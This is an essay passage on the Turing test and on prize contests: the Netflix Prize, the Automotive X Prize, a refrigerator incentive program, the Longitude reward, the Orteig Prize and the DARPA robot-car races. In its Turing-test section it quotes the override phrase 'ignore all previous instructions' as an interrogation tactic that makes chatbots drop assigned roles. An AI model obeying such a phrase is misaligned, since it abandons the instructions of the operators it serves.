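Defenders of Turing's idea say that all of these contests were too easy. A reader wrote to Salon in 2003 that the point of the test was its severity, and that entrants to the Loebner contest won by exploiting loose conditions that Loebner had refused to tighten. Such a win is a false positive, because the program passes without having the ability being tested. Loebner replied in Salon two days later that the "horrible rule" restricting conversation had gone, and asked how his contest now differed from what Turing had described. Dennett, who had chaired the prize committee, still called the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" years later, in his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009).

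A longer test would probably have defeated the early programs. They worked mostly from the judge's last remark, so they couldn't explain or build on what they had said ten minutes earlier. They would also have eventually run out of jokes. A programmer couldn't prepare an answer for everything, because if a judge can choose from a thousand sensible remarks at each turn, three turns allow a billion possible conversations. Seibel notes that a rule book covering even a short conversation in this way would not fit in the universe.

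Skilled judges would have caught the programs even sooner. Computer experts at the 1991 contest could easily tell them from the people. This is why more demanding versions of the test, such as the one in a 2002 bet between the technologists Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil, require hours of questioning.

Longer questioning is less effective at exposing language models. When Jones and Bergen extended their test to 15 minutes, interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona as the human 59 percent of the time, LLaMa-3.1 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. All the participants in this replication came from the online pool, where LLaMa had scored 65 percent in five minutes. The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little, though a drop of that size could be chance. The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each, so these were not really long interrogations.

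Neither team recruited experts, and the evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. In their 2023 study, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models were better at spotting them, but the three-party experiments showed no consistent effect. The judge's method seems to matter more. The most accurate interrogators typed strange or meaningless messages, or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions," which can make a model drop its assigned role. Few people tried either. Specialist knowledge can also help. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't discuss fear convincingly.

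A machine that got through several hours of this with determined experts would be far more impressive than Eugene Goostman. It would need a reliable memory, broad knowledge, a consistent account of itself and the ability to handle questions its makers had not foreseen, so passing would be good evidence of those abilities.

Failing the test would show much less than passing it. A model that obeys a strange command, or has never been frightened on a cliff, reveals that it is a machine, but not that it can't think. The philosopher Robert French made a similar objection, which Seibel illustrates with a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would think as well as anyone, but its ideas about long trousers and crawling would soon expose it to a good interrogator. Turing knew that his game could be unfair to a machine that thought in its own way, and called this objection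 "a very strong one." He answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine could play the game well anyway.

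## The Netflix and Automotive X Prizes: winning entries that were not put into use

Netflix could measure success much more easily than Loebner could. In October 2006 the company, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million for software that could predict its customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own program did. A team won in 2009, but Netflix never used the winning entry. In 2010 the X Prize Foundation divided $10 million among the makers of three vehicles that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. The foundation had required every team to plan for mass production, but none of the three vehicles was mass-produced.

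### Predicting the stars

Netflix customers rated films from one to five stars, and a program called Cinematch used the ratings to recommend other films. Netflix gave entrants about 100 million past ratings, without the customers' names, and asked them to predict a hidden set. Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains that teams could upload predictions once a day. Netflix posted their scores for part of the hidden set on a public leaderboard but judged the contest on the other part, for which it kept the scores secret. This stopped a team from winning by adjusting its program until it happened to fit the part with public scores.

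The score was the root-mean-square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √[ Σ(p − r)² / N ]

Here p is a predicted rating, r is the customer's actual rating, and N is the number of ratings. Suppose a program predicts 3, 4 and 5 stars for films that a customer rated 4, 4 and 3. The errors are 1, 0 and 2, their squares add up to 5, and the RMSE is √(5/3), or about 1.29. This is higher than the average error of 1 because squaring gives large errors more weight.

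Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the ratings that decided the contest, according to Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize*. The rules, published by Netflix (2006), required an improvement of at least 10 percent, so a winner needed 0.9525 × 0.90, or about 0.8572. This target was demanding, since Cinematch itself was only about 10 percent better than a trivial program that predicted each film's average rating.

The winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, was an alliance of former rivals. Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009) reports that it improved on Cinematch by 10.06 percent. That works out to a score of 0.9525 × (1 − 0.1006), or 0.8567. Another team matched it but submitted 20 minutes later.

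The RMSE had fallen by just under a tenth of a star. A change that small can still reorder the top of the list, because a program uses its predictions to rank thousands of films. According to a claim reported on Wikipedia, even a 1 percent improvement makes a significant difference to the ten films a customer sees first.

### Hundreds of models for the last 2 percent

Teams had passed an 8.5 percent improvement within 18 months, but needed about 16 more months to gain the last 1.5 percentage points. They made much of that final gain by blending, or combining many different models' predictions into one.

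BellKor, one of the teams that later formed the alliance, won a $50,000 progress prize in 2007 for the best result of the contest's first year. According to the team's description, cited by nlathia in *Netflix* (2007), its entry already blended 107 individual results. The winning entry of 2009 blended hundreds.

Blending works because different models make somewhat different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If n models each have an RMSE of s, and their errors have a correlation of c and average zero, then the RMSE of their average is

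s × √[ c + (1 − c)/n ]

In an invented example, each model has an error of 0.890, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.95. Averaging two models lowers the error to 0.879, averaging ten lowers it to 0.870, and averaging a hundred lowers it to 0.868. Adding the second model therefore reduces the error about five times as much as adding the last ninety. Real teams gave better models more weight, but they faced the same diminishing returns.

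| Predictions | RMSE | Compared with Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Each film's average rating | 1.0540 | 11% worse |
| Cinematch | 0.9525 | – |
| Two methods from the 2007 entry, combined | About 0.88 | About 7.5% better |
| The full 2007 entry | 0.8712 | 8.43% better |
| Required to win | 0.8572 | 10% better |
| The winning entry of 2009 | 0.8567 | 10.06% better |

(Some of these scores come from the leaderboard ratings, on which Cinematch scored 0.9514, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

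The rules rewarded accuracy and did not limit a program's complexity, so entrants had good reason to add the last ninety models. Netflix would have had to rebuild all of them for its own computers and keep them running.

### What Netflix used

Two Netflix engineers, Amatriain and Basilico (2012), gave the company's account in *Netflix Recommendations*, a two-part blog post. Netflix put two methods from the 2007 entry into use. One was matrix factorisation, which describes each film and each customer by a short list of numbers. One number might stand for how violent a film is, and the matching number for how much a customer likes violence, although the program works out the numbers from the ratings and nobody labels them. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results shows how well the film suits the customer. The other method was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network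 that learns which ratings tend to occur together.

These two methods alone produced about three-quarters of the improvement that later won the million dollars. They still needed work because the contest code handled 100 million ratings, while Netflix had more than 5 billion and was constantly receiving more. In 2015, Netflix was still using methods from the contest to predict ratings.

The engineers also tested some of the later methods on past data and decided that the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the engineering effort. They added that the company's priorities had changed by then. These two explanations point to different faults, though people often conflate them.

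The measure was flawed because RMSE doesn't account for the engineering effort or computing a prediction requires. The contest therefore ranked a blend of hundreds of models above a pair of models with nearly the same score. Netflix could have foreseen this and limited the number of models or the computing time.

The change in priorities is harder to blame on the rules. Netflix began streaming films in January 2007, three months into the contest. When it mailed DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a film. With streaming, it could see what people played and when they stopped watching. In 2017 it replaced the five-star scale with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a change announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*. Its help pages now list the time of day, the device and how long a customer watched a title among the factors behind its recommendations. The contest's entrants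 had spent three years getting better at predicting star ratings, which were becoming less useful to Netflix.

Cost probably mattered more in 2009. Netflix kept the two simpler methods for years after streaming took over, so accurate predictions of star ratings were still worth something to it, but not enough to justify the cost of the full blend. The two causes were also connected, because Netflix had less reason to spend money on predicting star ratings as it relied on them less. At the award ceremony, the company had said that the 10.06 percent gain translated into twice as much customer satisfaction with its recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with leaving most of the winning entry unused.

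It was also unclear whether accuracy in predicting ratings was a good measure of recommendation quality. Even a perfect forecast of how many stars someone will give a film doesn't settle which films to show them tonight. Netflix's engineers later had trouble with models that improved on past data without matching improvements with real customers, and found that deep learning could make the mismatch worse.

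The contest was still a good bargain in some ways. Netflix got its two useful methods from an entry that had earned $50,000, although the million-dollar prize presumably attracted so many good teams. Researchers got the largest set of film ratings yet released. The rules also required the winners to publish their methods and let them license the work to other companies. Matrix factorisation became a standard tool for recommending products of all kinds, so businesses that had not paid for the prize also benefited from it.

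### A car with a business plan

The X Prize Foundation tried harder to ensure its winners would be useful. In 2007 it announced $10 million for a car that could travel 100 miles on a gallon and sell at a reasonable price. The insurer Progressive later agreed to fund the prize. Autoblog's *What Did The X-Prize Achieve?* (2010) quotes the organisers as saying the contest was meant to "inspire a new generation of viable, safe and super fuel-efficient vehicles."

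The organisers used miles per gallon equivalent (MPGe) to compare electric cars with others. A US gallon of petrol holds about 33.7 kilowatt-hours of energy, so a car that uses 33.7 kilowatt-hours to go 100 miles achieves 100 MPGe, whatever it runs on. They split the contest into a mainstream class for four-seat cars and an alternative class for vehicles with two seats, side by side or one behind the other.

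| Condition | What the rules required | How the organisers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 100 MPGe | Track and laboratory tests |
| Emissions | Under 200 grams of CO₂ equivalent per mile, counting the production of the fuel or electricity | Calculated from the energy used |
| Practicality | A range of 200 miles (mainstream) or 100 miles (alternative), highway speeds, and ordinary features such as wipers and headlights | Inspection and track tests |
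| Safety | A design that would meet US safety standards in production | Design documents, plus braking and handling tests |
| Production | A credible plan to make, sell and support 10,000 vehicles a year by 2014 | Design documents and a business plan |

For electric cars, the emissions limit was stricter than the headline efficiency figure. They needed about 114 MPGe to meet it, because emissions from power stations counted too. The safety rules let teams leave space for airbags without fitting them.

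These rules excluded anything like the Gossamer Condor. Of the 111 teams that registered, 43 passed the review of their designs and plans, and Autoblog reports that the demands for safety, affordability and a business plan eliminated more than a few entries. By the end of the qualifying races in June 2010, 12 teams were left.

The foundation announced the winners on 16 September 2010:

| Team | Vehicle | Score | Prize |
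|---|---|---|---|
| Edison2 | Very Light Car, a four-seater weighing under 450 kg | 102.5 MPGe | $5 million |
| Li-ion Motors | Wave II, a two-seat electric car | 187 MPGe | $2.5 million |
| X-Tracer | An enclosed electric motorcycle with stabilising wheels | 205.3 MPGe | $2.5 million |

Edison2's car ran on E85, a fuel made mostly of ethanol. Ethanol holds less energy than petrol, so the car went just under 69 miles per gallon of E85. The engines in both of the team's cars failed before the final laboratory tests, and the organisers accepted reports from an independent tester instead. No other team was left in the mainstream class, so applying the rules strictly would have left half the prize money unclaimed.

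None of the winners came close to producing 10,000 vehicles a year. Edison2 built more prototypes, including an electric one, but never a production car. Li-ion Motors didn't put the Wave II into production either. Peraves, the Swiss company behind X-Tracer, took its design furthest. It had been making enclosed motorcycles since the 1980s, and sold electric ones in small numbers.

A production plan is weak evidence of future production because a team can write one without solving the problems it describes. Judges can check whether the parts exist and the costs add up, but not whether investors will pay for a factory or the public will buy the car. Teams also have an incentive to be optimistic, since they keep the prize even if the plan later fails. The rules required only a plan that could work, not an attempt to carry it out. Actual production would have forced each company to find suppliers,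 pass crash tests and repair the cars it sold.

Efficient cars did reach the public soon afterwards, but from other companies. Nissan's electric Leaf went on sale in December 2010 with an official rating of 99 MPGe, and the 2013 model passed 100. The official test differed from the contest's, but the kind of car the foundation wanted was on sale within about three years. Little of this was due to the prize, because Nissan had shown the Leaf to the public in 2009. Large carmakers had mostly ignored the contest. The organisers created a separate division for these companies to show their most efficient models, then cancelled it for lack of entrants. The only confirmed entry was the Roadster from Tesla, a company that had already withdrawn from the main competition.

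### What Murray found

Fiona Murray, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, studied the car contest while it was running. In *Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012), she, Stern and colleagues examined its objectives, design and performance. They watched the main events, interviewed teams, organisers and sponsors, and surveyed participants several times. They compared their findings with economists' models of prizes and with what policymakers say about prizes.

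They found three main differences. Writing the specifications was more complicated than the theory suggests. Entrants responded to a different mix of incentives, and patents in particular did not play the expected role. Economists and policymakers had also overlooked how hard it is to govern a prize once it is under way.

MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) reports that the organisers began with one class and one race, but had to split the class and add two more races. Together the teams spent far more than the prize money, and three each spent more than they could have won. Many entrants told the researchers that winning wasn't an important motive. They wanted publicity, new markets or fun, so the spending may have been less wasteful than an economist might assume. Murray thought duplicated effort was worth paying for when nobody knew what the best solution would look like.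 The races and publicity events were also expensive to run, which sponsors tend to forget.

The study is good evidence of how a large prize works from the inside, but much weaker evidence of whether such a prize brings products to market, because it covers a single contest and was published two years before the date in the teams' production plans. The motives it found help explain why the business-plan rule achieved so little. A team that entered for fun or publicity had what it wanted by the day of the award, so it had no particular reason to build a factory.

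Burstein and Murray's *Governing Innovation Prizes* (2014) later used the same contest to study the problems of governing prizes. Edison2's broken engines illustrate why someone must be able to interpret the rules. A sponsor with more discretion over the award could also refuse to pay for a useless design, but paying for adoption instead of a demonstration is a more direct remedy.

### Thirty million dollars for refrigerators

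The car contest's organisers knew of a prize that had done this. The contest's senior director listed the Super Efficient Refrigerator Program of the early 1990s among the historical examples in *Driving Innovation via Incentive Prizes*, a presentation to a panel of presidential advisers (Shore, 2008). Whirlpool won that $30 million contest, which 24 American utilities ran.

The utilities wanted more than a good prototype. In a 1992 letter, later put online by the US Justice Department (Collier, Shannon 2014), their lawyers gave the goal as about 250,000 refrigerators between 1994 and 1997 that were at least 25 to 50 percent more efficient than the 1993 federal standard and contained no CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers would soon have to stop using CFCs as a coolant and in insulation, and the utilities feared that efficiency would stop improving as a result.

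Fourteen manufacturers submitted proposals, and two finalists built prototypes for testing. Whirlpool won in June 1993 with a large side-by-side model that beat the standard by nearly 30 percent. It would be paid only as it sold the refrigerators. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Cool $30 Million*, Whirlpool would receive about $120 for each one and expected to sell at least 250,000, enough to earn the full $30 million.

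Whirlpool's sales fell well short of the target. *Learning the Lessons of Market Transformation Programs* (Suozzo and Nadel, 1996) reported that they were behind schedule by December 1995, and later estimates put the total below 100,000. At $120 each, Whirlpool would have received less than $12 million. The utilities therefore didn't pay for adoption that didn't happen, whereas the X Prize Foundation paid its winners in full.

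Whirlpool blamed the paperwork that dealers had to complete for each sale, while other observers said Whirlpool had done too little to promote the model. Price also mattered. Lee and Conger (1996), in *Market Transformation*, an evaluation based partly on 135 interviews with dealers, estimated that the refrigerators would make up about 30 percent of sales in their category if they cost no more than similar models, and that each extra $100 would cut that share by about 10 percentage points. Whirlpool had planned to use the prize money to hold prices down, but some dealers charged $150 to $400 more than for a comparable refrigerator.

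Whirlpool also sold an almost identical refrigerator, the Energy-Wise, in the rest of the country, where the utilities paid it nothing. It soon discontinued that model, citing poor market acceptance, according to BuildingGreen's *Whirlpool Discontinues "Energy-Wise" Refrigerators*, while the subsidised version stayed on sale. This suggests that the payments were supporting sales without creating a market that could survive without them. A Whirlpool spokesman told Lee and Conger that the company could easily remove the efficient components when the program ended.

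The program had more success with the technology. In mid-1993 no major manufacturer offered a refrigerator that beat the standard by 25 percent. By January 1996 there were more than 75 such models, all free of CFCs. Whirlpool said it had already been developing many of the technologies, but that the contest pushed it into production much sooner. Lee and Conger thought that some rival models were a response to Whirlpool's, though most manufacturers denied any lasting effect. The efficiency of the average side-by-side refrigerator improved by about 5 percent a year both before and after the contest, with the big jump coming when the 1993 standard took effect.

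The winning refrigerator may have had its greatest influence on the next federal standard. Negotiators cited it as proof that manufacturers could make an efficient refrigerator without CFCs at a reasonable cost, and Suozzo and Nadel report that campaigners were reluctant to accept anything much less efficient. The resulting standard cut the energy use of the most popular types by nearly 30 percent, about the same reduction as Whirlpool's original model had achieved. It took effect in July 2001, eight years after the award, and manufacturers had to meet it whether or not customers cared about efficiency.

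Payment per sale works better when somebody has already promised to buy. In the mid-1990s the New York Power Authority asked for efficient apartment-sized refrigerators on behalf of New York City's public housing, which would take 20,000 a year. *Technology Procurement as a Market Transformation Tool*, by ten Cate, Harris and colleagues, lists the result as the purchase of 100,000 refrigerators that were 30 percent more efficient than conventional ones. Even a large order may not be enough. The US Department of Defense set aside $20 million for 6 million efficient light bulbs, but no manufacturer met its terms for price and performance, because one customer's order didn't justify a new assembly line.

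The approach also costs far more than a demonstration prize. The X Prize Foundation's $10 million would have covered $1,000 per car for one year's production of 10,000 cars. The US government was then offering electric car buyers a tax credit of up to $7,500.

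## Longitude, Lindbergh and the robot-car races: when the ambition followed

The utilities behind the refrigerator contest paid Whirlpool for each sale, so they didn't have to trust that a good prototype would lead to a product. The British Board of Longitude sought similar protection in 1765, but only after John Harrison's watch had met the strictest limit for the £20,000 longitude reward in its trial. The Board held back half the money until other makers could copy the watch. Marine timekeepers became cheap enough for wide use about forty years later. American air travel boomed after Charles Lindbergh won the Orteig Prize in 1927, and driverless taxis grew partly out of the robot-car races that the US military held between 2004 and 2007. Something useful followed in all three cases, though it wasn't always what the sponsor had asked for.

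### A watch that kept Portsmouth time

The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, so noon comes four minutes later for each degree a ship sails west. A navigator can get the local time from the sun, and if he also knows the time at his home port, the difference gives his longitude. In 1714 nobody had a clock that could keep the home port's time on a rolling ship, through heat and cold, for the weeks an ocean crossing took.

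Parliament wanted quicker voyages and fewer wrecks. Its Longitude Act of 1714 left the method open and offered three rewards that depended on accuracy, as the extract in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3* shows. A ship had to try the method on a voyage to the West Indies, and the money was due once the commissioners had found it "practicable and useful at sea." At four minutes to the degree, the limits and the two trials of Harrison's watch, H4, compare as follows:

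| | Error in time | Error in longitude | Distance at the equator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for £10,000 | 4 min | 1° | 60 nautical miles |
| Limit for £15,000 | 2 min 40 s | 2/3° | 40 nautical miles |
| Limit for £20,000 | 2 min | 1/2° | 30 nautical miles |
| H4 at Jamaica, 1762 | 5.1 s | 0.02° | 1.3 nautical miles |
| H4 at Barbados, 1764 | 38.4 s | 0.16° | 9.6 nautical miles |

A voyage to the West Indies took about six weeks, so a watch could drift by no more than 120 seconds in 42 days, or just under three seconds a day. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* gives three seconds a day as the target for Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking. He spent more than twenty years on three large sea clocks, with some money from the commissioners, before he turned to H4, which looks like a large pocket watch. Its balance wheel is bigger than an ordinary watch's,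 swings more widely and ticks five times a second. A ship's slow roll disturbs a fast, energetic balance much less than a gentle one.

Harrison's son William took H4 to Jamaica in 1761. On the way he predicted that the ship would reach Madeira sooner than the crew expected, and the captain was so impressed that he asked to buy the Harrisons' next timekeeper. According to Adam Smith, Esq. (2013), the watch was 5.1 seconds slow when it reached Jamaica, after allowing for its rate, the steady amount it gained or lost each day. A navigator can correct for a steady rate, so only changes in the rate cause errors in his longitude.

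The commissioners decided that the trial wasn't sufficient. Their technical objection was reasonable, because nobody knew Jamaica's longitude well enough to check a result that close. For the second trial they sent an astronomer, Nevil Maskelyne, ahead to Barbados to fix the island's position from the moons of Jupiter. Observers everywhere see one of these moons disappear into Jupiter's shadow at the same instant, so the difference between two observers' local times gives their difference in longitude.

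Accounts of the watch's error at Barbados range from 34.4 to 39.2 seconds, and the table uses the figure from the Naval Historical Society of Australia. Humphrey Quill's biography of Harrison, excerpted in HPDST's *Second Trial of John Harrison’s H.4 to the West Indies*, reports that the observations of Jupiter's moons placed the island within 8.77 miles of its true longitude. The longitude used to test the watch was therefore wrong by nearly as much as the watch appeared to be. Even if the two errors added up, the total would be about 18 miles, well inside the limit of 30.

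In early 1765 the Board of Longitude, as the commissioners became known, agreed that the watch had kept time within the strictest limit in the Act and "even considerably within the same," according to the Captain Cook Society's *Solving the Problem of Longitude*.

### Why the Board held back half

The Board then recommended paying Harrison £10,000 once he explained how H4 worked. He would get the other £10,000, less what he had already received, when other makers showed they could produce similar timekeepers. Parliament made these terms law in May 1765. The Harrisons replied that the full reward was already due under the Act of 1714 and that the commissioners had changed the rules.

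They had a strong case. The 1714 Act did not mention copies or require an inventor to reveal trade secrets, and the Board agreed that the watch had passed. Harrison was 71 and had worked on the problem for more than thirty years. He also had reason to doubt that the judges were impartial. Maskelyne favoured a rival method based on the moon, had tested it on the same expedition to Barbados, and joined the Board as Astronomer Royal in 1765.

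The Board's case was that Parliament had meant to pay for more than a single watch, which could guide only one ship. The Act offered its reward for a method, and it is hard to call something a method if only one man can carry it out. Viscount Barrington, a member of the Board, defended the new terms in the House of Commons. According to Cambridge Digital Library's *The Barrington Papers*, he said the Board didn't doubt the trial, but needed to understand the watch and know that others could make it before it would have a "practicable and useful solution."

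Bennett (2014), in *James Short and John Harrison*, explains why this worry was so acute. Harrison's admirers credited him with a natural genius that owed nothing to training. This praise counted against him when he asked for the reward, because it gave people reason to suspect that H4 had kept time only because an obsessive maker had spent years adjusting it. In 1763, Parliament had appointed a commission to learn the watch's secrets. Its members wanted Harrison to take the watch apart, answer questions, instruct other workmen and perform "experimental exhibitions," a phrase he said baffled him. He protested that he couldn't afford workmen to make duplicates. The telescope maker James Short was the only member to side with him.

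The commission was also asking for an explanation that may be impossible to put into words. Some of the astronomers involved polished telescope mirrors as a hobby and knew how hard it was to describe the technique in writing. Isaac Newton had told his readers that they would learn the art better from practice than from his description. Short never disclosed how he made his superb mirrors, and people who searched for his secret after he died didn't find one. On this view, a written explanation of H4 would have been weak evidence that anyone else could make it. A working copy by another watchmaker was a much better test, and the Board was right to want one.

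The timing of the requirement for copies is harder to defend. The commissioners had been meeting Harrison since 1737 and could have told him then that part of the reward would depend on copies. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Board hardened its position through legislation while the Harrisons lobbied and published pamphlets against it.

Discretion let the Board avoid paying in full for what might have been a one-off success, but entrants who expect a sponsor to add conditions will value the prize less. If an inventor thinks there is an even chance that the sponsor will withhold half of a £20,000 reward, the reward is worth only £15,000 to him, and he may have decades of work to pay for. A sponsor can get most of the benefit of discretion without discouraging entrants by announcing in advance that part of the money depends on a copy,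 and by choosing judges with no interest in a rival entry. Parliament wrote stricter conditions into a new Longitude Act in 1774, though it also cut the rewards (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025, *Managing, Communicating and Judging Longitude after Harrison, 1774–c. 1800*).

### Copies and cheaper copies

In August 1765 Harrison explained the watch on oath to six experts and to Maskelyne, who, Harrison complained, had insisted on attending. Harrison then received his first £10,000, less an advance. The Board sent H4 to the Royal Observatory, where Maskelyne tested it for ten months and found that it gained nearly 20 seconds a day. Over six weeks, a navigator who didn't correct for that gain would be off by 14 minutes, or about 210 nautical miles at the equator. Maskelyne argued that taking the watch apart and putting it back together had changed its rate, so nobody could trust a timekeeper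 after a repair. Harrison answered with a pamphlet, *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767), in which he accused Maskelyne of taking the key of the clock from the man who normally kept it.

The Board paid another watchmaker, Larcum Kendall, £450 to make a copy. James Cook took this watch, K1, on his second voyage, from 1772 to 1775, along with three timekeepers by John Arnold, as Richard Dunn notes in *John Harrison and the Board of Longitude go digital*. K1 kept time well from the tropics to the Antarctic, and Cook came to rely on it. Its performance showed that someone else could make such a watch. Parliament had lost patience before Cook returned, and in 1773 it voted Harrison a further £8,750. He died three years later, and the Board never formally awarded him the full £20,000.

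Very few shipowners could pay £450 for a watch. Kendall made two simpler versions for £200 and £100, but they were less accurate. In the 1780s Arnold and another London maker, Thomas Earnshaw, developed timekeepers that were accurate and much easier to make in quantity. Unlike Harrison's design, theirs let the balance wheel swing almost freely, with only a brief push from the mechanism. Pierre Le Roy had built a timekeeper on similar principles in France in the 1760s. So the secrets the Board had fought to obtain probably mattered less to later makers than the proof that a watch could do the job. The Board went on rewarding improvements, and gave £3,000 each to Earnshaw and to Arnold's family.

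Royal Museums Greenwich dates the wider use of these timekeepers, which came to be called chronometers, to the start of the 1800s. The Royal Navy began to issue them routinely in about 1825. Wider use therefore came about forty years after the Barbados trial, and routine issue in the navy about sixty years after it.

Many navigators were finding their longitude before then by the method that Maskelyne favoured. The moon moves against the stars by roughly its own width every hour, so a navigator can use it as a clock. He measures the angle between the moon and a star, then looks up when an observer at Greenwich would see the same angle. The method needs only a good sextant and a book of tables, but the angle must be measured precisely. The moon moves by about 33 sixtieths of a degree per hour, so an error of one-sixtieth of a degree throws the time out by nearly two minutes and the longitude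 by about 27 nautical miles. The calculation was also long, but the same Act that withheld half of Harrison's reward paid for work on lunar tables and let the Board publish the Nautical Almanac, which made the method practical from 1767. The Board had put public money into both methods, and navigators could use the lunar one before watches became cheap.

### An aircraft for one flight

Raymond Orteig asked for much less than Parliament had. His May 1919 letter to the Aero Club of America announcing the $25,000 prize said he wanted to encourage brave aviators and did not mention airlines. Lindbergh flew non-stop from New York to Paris on 20 and 21 May 1927, covering about 3,600 miles in 33 and a half hours.

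The Ryan company of San Diego built Lindbergh's aircraft, the *Spirit of St. Louis*, by adapting one of its mail planes. It lengthened the wings by ten feet to lift about 450 gallons of petrol, roughly half the weight at take-off. Lindbergh wanted the main tank in front of him so that a crash wouldn't crush him between it and the engine. This left him without a windscreen, so to see straight ahead he had to use a periscope or turn the aircraft and look out of the side. He left out a radio and a parachute to save weight. He also flew alone, with a single engine, while several of his rivals had planned to take a crew and three engines. Each of these choices made the crossing more likely to succeed, but together they made the aircraft useless for carrying passengers.

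Smithsonian magazine's *Everybody has won and all must have prizes*, an essay sceptical of prizes for spaceflight, concludes that Orteig's money "succeeded in producing a PR stunt." It argues that the builders optimised the aircraft to win the prize and did nothing to advance aeronautics or prepare for a transatlantic service. It attributes the later boom in commercial aviation more to the frenzy over Lindbergh's fame than to the flight itself.

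The criticism of the aircraft is fair, since the *Spirit of St. Louis* was a purpose-built entry by the standard of Kremer's prize. Clarence Chamberlin's flight two weeks later also suggests that Lindbergh had not moved the technology forward. Chamberlin flew farther, from New York to Germany, and carried a passenger. His aircraft had been ready before Lindbergh left, but a legal dispute had kept it on the ground. Reliable engines had made the crossing possible by 1927, and somebody would almost certainly have completed it that summer.

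But "stunt" is a weaker criticism of the Orteig Prize than it would be of the X Prize, which was modelled on it. Orteig got the flight he asked for, and the larger claims for his prize came mostly from later admirers. If he wanted to encourage aviators, publicity was a good way to do it.

### Whether Lindbergh started the boom

US airlines carried about 5,800 passengers in 1926, fewer than 9,000 in 1927, nearly 50,000 in 1928 and about 173,000 in 1929. Passenger numbers grew thirtyfold in three years, with the largest proportional jump in the year after Lindbergh's flight. Lindbergh spent much of the second half of 1927 touring all 48 states in the *Spirit of St. Louis*, with money from a fund the Guggenheim family had set up to promote aviation. Huge crowds came to see him, and investors put money into aircraft companies.

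Lindbergh's flight may have contributed to the growth in American air travel, as the timing suggests, but other causes arrived at almost the same time. A 1925 law let the Post Office pay private companies to carry mail, which gave them an income while they looked for passengers. A 1926 law made the federal government responsible for licensing pilots, inspecting aircraft and marking air routes. Ford's three-engined airliner, which could carry about a dozen people, first flew that year. American passenger numbers also started from almost nothing. Germany's subsidised national airline carried more than 50,000 passengers in 1926, about ten times the American total, before anyone had won the prize. With mail contracts and better aircraft, the United States would probably have closed much of that gap anyway.

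Lindbergh probably brought the boom forward by making flying seem respectable and exciting, but a national total can't separate his influence from that of the mail contracts. The essay in Smithsonian magazine adds that publicity was so effective in aviation because enthusiasts could take part. Amateurs were already building aircraft in barns, and the First World War had left plenty of cheap surplus planes, whereas people inspired by SpaceShipOne had no used rockets to buy.

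Passenger service on Lindbergh's route took much longer. Airships carried paying passengers non-stop across the North Atlantic from 1928, and the *Hindenburg* ran a regular summer service in 1936, but it burned the following year. Pan American's flying boats began carrying passengers in 1939, stopping to refuel on the way. Non-stop aeroplane service was hardest from east to west, against the prevailing wind. Airliners that could regularly fly non-stop in both directions, such as the Douglas DC-7C, entered service in 1956, 29 years after the prize. Military spending in the Second World War contributed far more to their large engines and the long runways they used than the *Spirit of St. Louis* did.

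### Three robot-car races

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put the ambition behind its robot-car races in writing. Its *Congressional Mandate*, published for the first race, cites Congress's goal that one-third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. It also cites the law that allowed DARPA to give cash prizes, which Congress had framed as a way to promote science and engineering in support of military missions.

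DARPA turned this into a race for vehicles that had to drive themselves, with no help from a person once they had started.

| Race | Course | Result | Prize money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | Nobody finished; the best vehicle went 7.4 miles | None, of $1 million offered |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | Five finished; Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours 54 minutes | $2 million |
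| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets with other traffic | Six finished; Carnegie Mellon University's Boss won in 4 hours 10 minutes | $3.5 million, among three teams |

The leading vehicle in 2004, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck on the edge of a hairpin bend and spun its wheels until the rubber smoked. Nineteen months later, all but one of the 23 finalists went farther than it had. Stanley's lasers measured the shape of the ground for about 25 metres ahead, too short a distance for driving fast. Its software recorded the colour and texture of ground the lasers had measured as smooth, then searched the camera image for similar ground farther off. When the road looked clear well beyond the lasers' range, Stanley could speed up.

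The desert race still left out most of driving. Teams received the route as a list of map coordinates two hours before the start. Carnegie Mellon's team had a roomful of people spend that time planning its vehicles' path and speed in detail, and the vehicles came second and third. DARPA paused a vehicle whenever another needed to pass, so none had to deal with moving traffic. DARPA could have stopped once its criteria were met, but it announced a third race, on the streets of a disused air base in California. There the vehicles had to merge, park, take turns at junctions and obey the state's traffic laws among dozens of human-driven cars.

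Like the Board of Longitude, DARPA used its discretion to ask for more once it had seen what the entrants could do. But it paid Stanford in full for the 2005 race and put the harder conditions into a new contest, with new money and rules that every team could read before entering. A sponsor can do this only if it can afford to run the contest again.

### Few combat vehicles, many taxis

The armed forces fell far short of one-third. Before the deadline, the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. The Army had found unmanned vehicles useful for some jobs, such as dealing with roadside bombs.

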